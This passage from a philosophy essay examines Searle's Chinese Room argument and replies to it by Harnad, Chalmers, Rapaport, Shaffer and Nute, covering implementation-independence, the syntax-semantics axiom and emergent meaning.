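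Whether the revised thesis is new depends on what the architecture includes. If it consists of memory cells, basic operations and the links between them, a more detailed program can specify all of them. The thesis is then the old one with a better choice of C, and Searle can change the room so that it runs that program. If the architecture includes something that no list of states and transitions captures, such as parts that truly work at the same time, then Searle was right that the program alone isn't enough.

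Even then, Searle would have shown less than he wanted. In 1990 he concluded that anything with a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains, and that an artificial brain would have to duplicate the specific powers of real ones, but this required a further axiom, that brains cause minds. The room itself gives no reason to think that the missing ingredient is biological. Harnad similarly thinks the argument defeats only the view that cognition is nothing but computation. He thinks it allows for hybrid systems that combine computation with something else, and doesn't require researchers to copy the brain.

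### How far the operator's report reaches

The operator can report only on himself, so Searle needs a principle that connects him with computers he has never seen. Implementation-independence provides it. Harnad calls it the "soft underbelly" of computationalism, his name for the theory that mental states are just computational states. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Suppose that understanding Chinese is nothing more than running C.
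2. Then, if two systems run C, either both understand Chinese or neither does.
3. The operator runs C and does not understand Chinese.
4. Therefore nothing that runs C understands Chinese.

Step 4 contradicts step 1, so if step 3 is true, step 1 must be false. But without step 1 we no longer have any reason to accept step 2, so the argument doesn't prove step 4. A particular computer might run C and also understand Chinese because of something else about it. Searle accepts this, since he allows that hardware might conceivably give off consciousness, much as his own computers give off heat and a humming noise. He finds the idea scientifically hopeless, and says a defender of strong AI couldn't use it anyway.

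Someone could also reason in the opposite direction. If a computer that runs C understands Chinese, then by step 2 the operator's system does too. Which direction is better depends on which starting point has better evidence. Searle has the operator's sincere report that he doesn't understand Chinese. The defender has the computer's answers, but the room gives the same answers, so they can't show that the computer understands Chinese and the room doesn't. Searle therefore has the stronger starting point, as long as the operator's report is good evidence about the system that runs C, which supporters of the systems reply deny.

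If the match fails, step 3 is false. The operator is still right that he doesn't understand Chinese, but he isn't running C, so strong AI survives. If implementation-independence fails instead, the operator may well be running C, but his lack of understanding doesn't show whether a computer running C would understand. Critics who answer the argument this way give up step 1, a change Harnad describes as a conversion from computationalism to "implementationalism".

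Harnad points out that the report also isn't evidence about a hybrid system, such as a robot whose understanding of Chinese would depend partly on how its camera responds to light. The operator could do all the arithmetic on the numbers from the camera, but he couldn't reproduce its response to light with a pencil, so he would never be the whole system. This doesn't defend strong AI, because the robot's understanding would depend on more than its program.

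The operator's report is also limited by the word "understand", because he can deny that he understands Chinese only if understanding is something he would notice. Harnad accepts this and says that we mean conscious understanding. He grants that someone who can't recall a phone number may still dial it correctly from muscle memory, and that we might call this unconscious knowledge. But he thinks that exchanging letters with a pen pal for a lifetime in this way would be more like sleepwalking than like knowing a language. He is probably right about the ordinary use of the word. Anyone who thinks that a program could produce understanding without consciousness would need evidence other than the match between the room and the computer.

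### Searle's argument without the room

In 1990 Searle set out an argument that doesn't mention a room, an operator or a rule book. He presented the premises as axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.

From these axioms, Searle concluded that programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them. He uses "syntax" for the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics" for what the symbols mean. If the third axiom is true and strong enough to support his conclusion, a failed match removes a vivid illustration but leaves the argument intact.

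Searle describes the relation between this axiom and the room in two ways. In the 1990 article, he introduces the axiom as the point that the room "demonstrated". In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, from the same year, he says that the room argument "rests on" the axiom, which he calls a "simple logical truth". If the room supports the axiom, the axiom loses that support when the match fails. If the axiom is a logical truth, it doesn't need the room, but it has to be more than a definition to refute strong AI.

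The axiom is true on a modest reading. Logicians first specify the symbols of a formal language and the rules for combining them, then assign meanings separately. The rules don't determine what the symbols are about. But strong AI is a claim about machines running programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett remarks that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. Searle's conclusion refutes strong AI only if the axiom means that no system gets mental contents by *running* a program, which strong AI's defenders deny. Shaffer says that Searle can't just assert this stronger reading without begging the question.

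Searle replies that he didn't argue for the axiom at length because imagining it to be false leads to inconsistencies. He supposes that the symbols in the room had Chinese meanings. The operator might get bored and treat them as chess moves, while someone looking through the window might treat them as stock-market predictions. Searle asks which semantics the system is "giving off now". Since people could assign unlimited interpretations to the symbols, he concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own.

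This is inconsistent only if a symbol means whatever an onlooker takes it to mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photo of Turing, which is still a photo of Turing when someone mistakes him for another man. An eavesdropper could treat two Chinese speakers' remarks about hamburgers as chess moves, but the speakers would still be talking about hamburgers. Searle would say that their words get their meaning from their minds. That is true, but he set out to decide whether running C creates a mind, so he can't assume that the room has none.

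### Cakes and recipes

Chalmers parodied the axioms with an argument about baking, which the encyclopedia summarizes:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The conclusion is silly, because people make cakes by following recipes all the time. The fact that a written recipe isn't crumbly doesn't show that what you make from it isn't crumbly. Searle argues in the same way from what programs are to what happens when something runs them.

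Searle could reply that a recipe calls for flour and an oven, so a cook who uses sand hasn't followed it, whereas a program can run on any material capable of running it. A cake is crumbly because of its ingredients, but a defender of strong AI can't appeal to what the computer is made of. Searle made a similar point against the Churchlands' luminous room.

This reply weakens the comparison with cakes, but it leaves out the pattern in which a machine's states cause one another when a program runs. That pattern exists only where something is running, so it isn't abstract, and beer cans and silicon can share it, so it isn't a material. Chalmers calls a property an organizational invariant if it depends only on a system's functional organization. Sorting a list of names is an organizational invariant, because anything that goes through the right steps ends up with the names in order, but crumbliness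 isn't, because a simulated cake doesn't crumble. Searle thinks understanding is like crumbliness in this respect, Chalmers thinks it is like sorting, and the three axioms don't settle which of them is right.

### Can syntax be enough?

Rapaport rejects the third axiom itself, not the step from programs to running programs. In "Semantics as Syntax" (American Philosophical Association, *Philosophy and Computers*, 2017), he argues that semantics is nothing but syntax, where syntax is broadly the study of any set of objects, their properties and the relations among them.

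He begins with a system of marks that he deliberately leaves unexplained. One rule lets anyone who has F2(A, B) write A. Another lets anyone who has both F3(A, B) and A write B. A reader can apply these rules correctly without knowing what they are for. The rules make sense once one reads F2 as "and" and F3 as "if … then".

So far this seems to favor Searle, since the meaning comes from outside the marks. One could also read the same F2 as two switches in a row, which let current through only if both are closed, and we couldn't tell from the marks which reading was correct. Rapaport agrees that semantics normally needs two domains, the marks and the things they stand for. But those things also have properties and relations to one another, so they have a syntax of their own in his wide sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that understanding consists in linking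 symbols, such as Chinese words, to concepts that the system also represents syntactically. The links are then relations within a single system, so they count as syntax too.

A richer book could include links of this kind, such as links from the Chinese word for hamburger to stored patterns for bread and meat, and to numbers from a camera that once pointed at a hamburger. Searle would say that the operator could follow all the links and still not know that any of them concerned food. Rapaport can answer that the operator may understand Chinese without knowing that he does, but then the dispute is again about whether the operator's report is decisive.

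Searle and Rapaport may also disagree less than they seem to. The philosopher Jason Ford argued that they are at cross purposes because they use "syntax" and "semantics" differently. Rapaport (2010) replied in *Yes, She Was!* that Ford had misunderstood him, but Ford's worry still seems reasonable. Searle uses "syntax" to mean what the operator can tell from the shapes of symbols and his rules for them, whereas Rapaport holds that networks of neurons and the world itself have syntax. It is much easier to believe that syntax in this wide sense is enough for meaning, but the claim is then less informative about computer programs in particular.

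Other philosophers, including Fred Dretske, think that a state gets its meaning from its causal connections with whatever it represents. Roughly, a system has the concept of a kiwi if it uses a state to represent the presence of kiwis, and kiwis are connected with that state in the right way. These philosophers reject Searle's view that meaning depends on consciousness. But they can hardly object to his third axiom on behalf of strong AI, because a program doesn't include the kiwis that its states would need to be connected with.

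### One operator and every program

Even if the match is perfect, Searle has to get from the operator to a conclusion about syntax in general. Shaffer reconstructs Searle's argument in nine steps. The first six describe the room. Step 7 is that if those six can all be true together, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Step 8 is that they can, and step 9 is the conclusion that syntax is not sufficient.

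Shaffer says that critics can't dispute the six descriptive steps one by one, because Searle stipulates them. But those steps don't include the claim that the operator runs the same program as a computer. Searle can stipulate which rules the operator follows, but he needs an argument to show that following them counts as running C. Shaffer doesn't pursue this, and grants that the room matches a computer in its states and transitions as well as its answers.

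He himself objects to step 7, which infers a claim about all syntax from one operator's ignorance. As a counterexample, he imagines a world where meaning emerges from rich enough symbol systems, and he adds that ours may be such a world. Nature already has emergent properties, such as liquidity, so he sees no special reason to rule out emergent meaning. To repair the argument, Searle would have to show that emergent meaning is impossible.

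Nute (2011) replies in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids* that Shaffer has misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise, and that Searle's argument doesn't contain the error. The scope of a word like "possible" or "necessary" is the part of a sentence it applies to. Shaffer takes Searle to claim that there is *no* possible world in which an operator like this understands Chinese. Searle needs only one possible system that runs C without understanding, because that refutes the claim that whatever runs C must understand, even if operators in other worlds do understand.

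This defends Searle's conclusion about C, but he still has to deal with richer programs, and he can do so only by offering to run each one. This defense also assumes that "must" covers every possible world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt concede that Searle refutes "logical strong AI", the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands. They defend only "empirical strong AI", the thesis that a computer can be programmed to meet our ordinary criteria for understanding.

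Chalmers defends a thesis between these two. He claims that implementing certain computations is sufficient for a mind, but only given the actual laws of nature. He allows that any computation could logically take place without consciousness, and says the same of anything a brain does. An operator in a world with different laws is not a counterexample to his thesis, just as a world where water boils at 50 degrees wouldn't refute our physics. Searle would need an operator who is possible under the actual laws, and it is far from clear that those laws allow a human being to live long enough to run a large language model alone.
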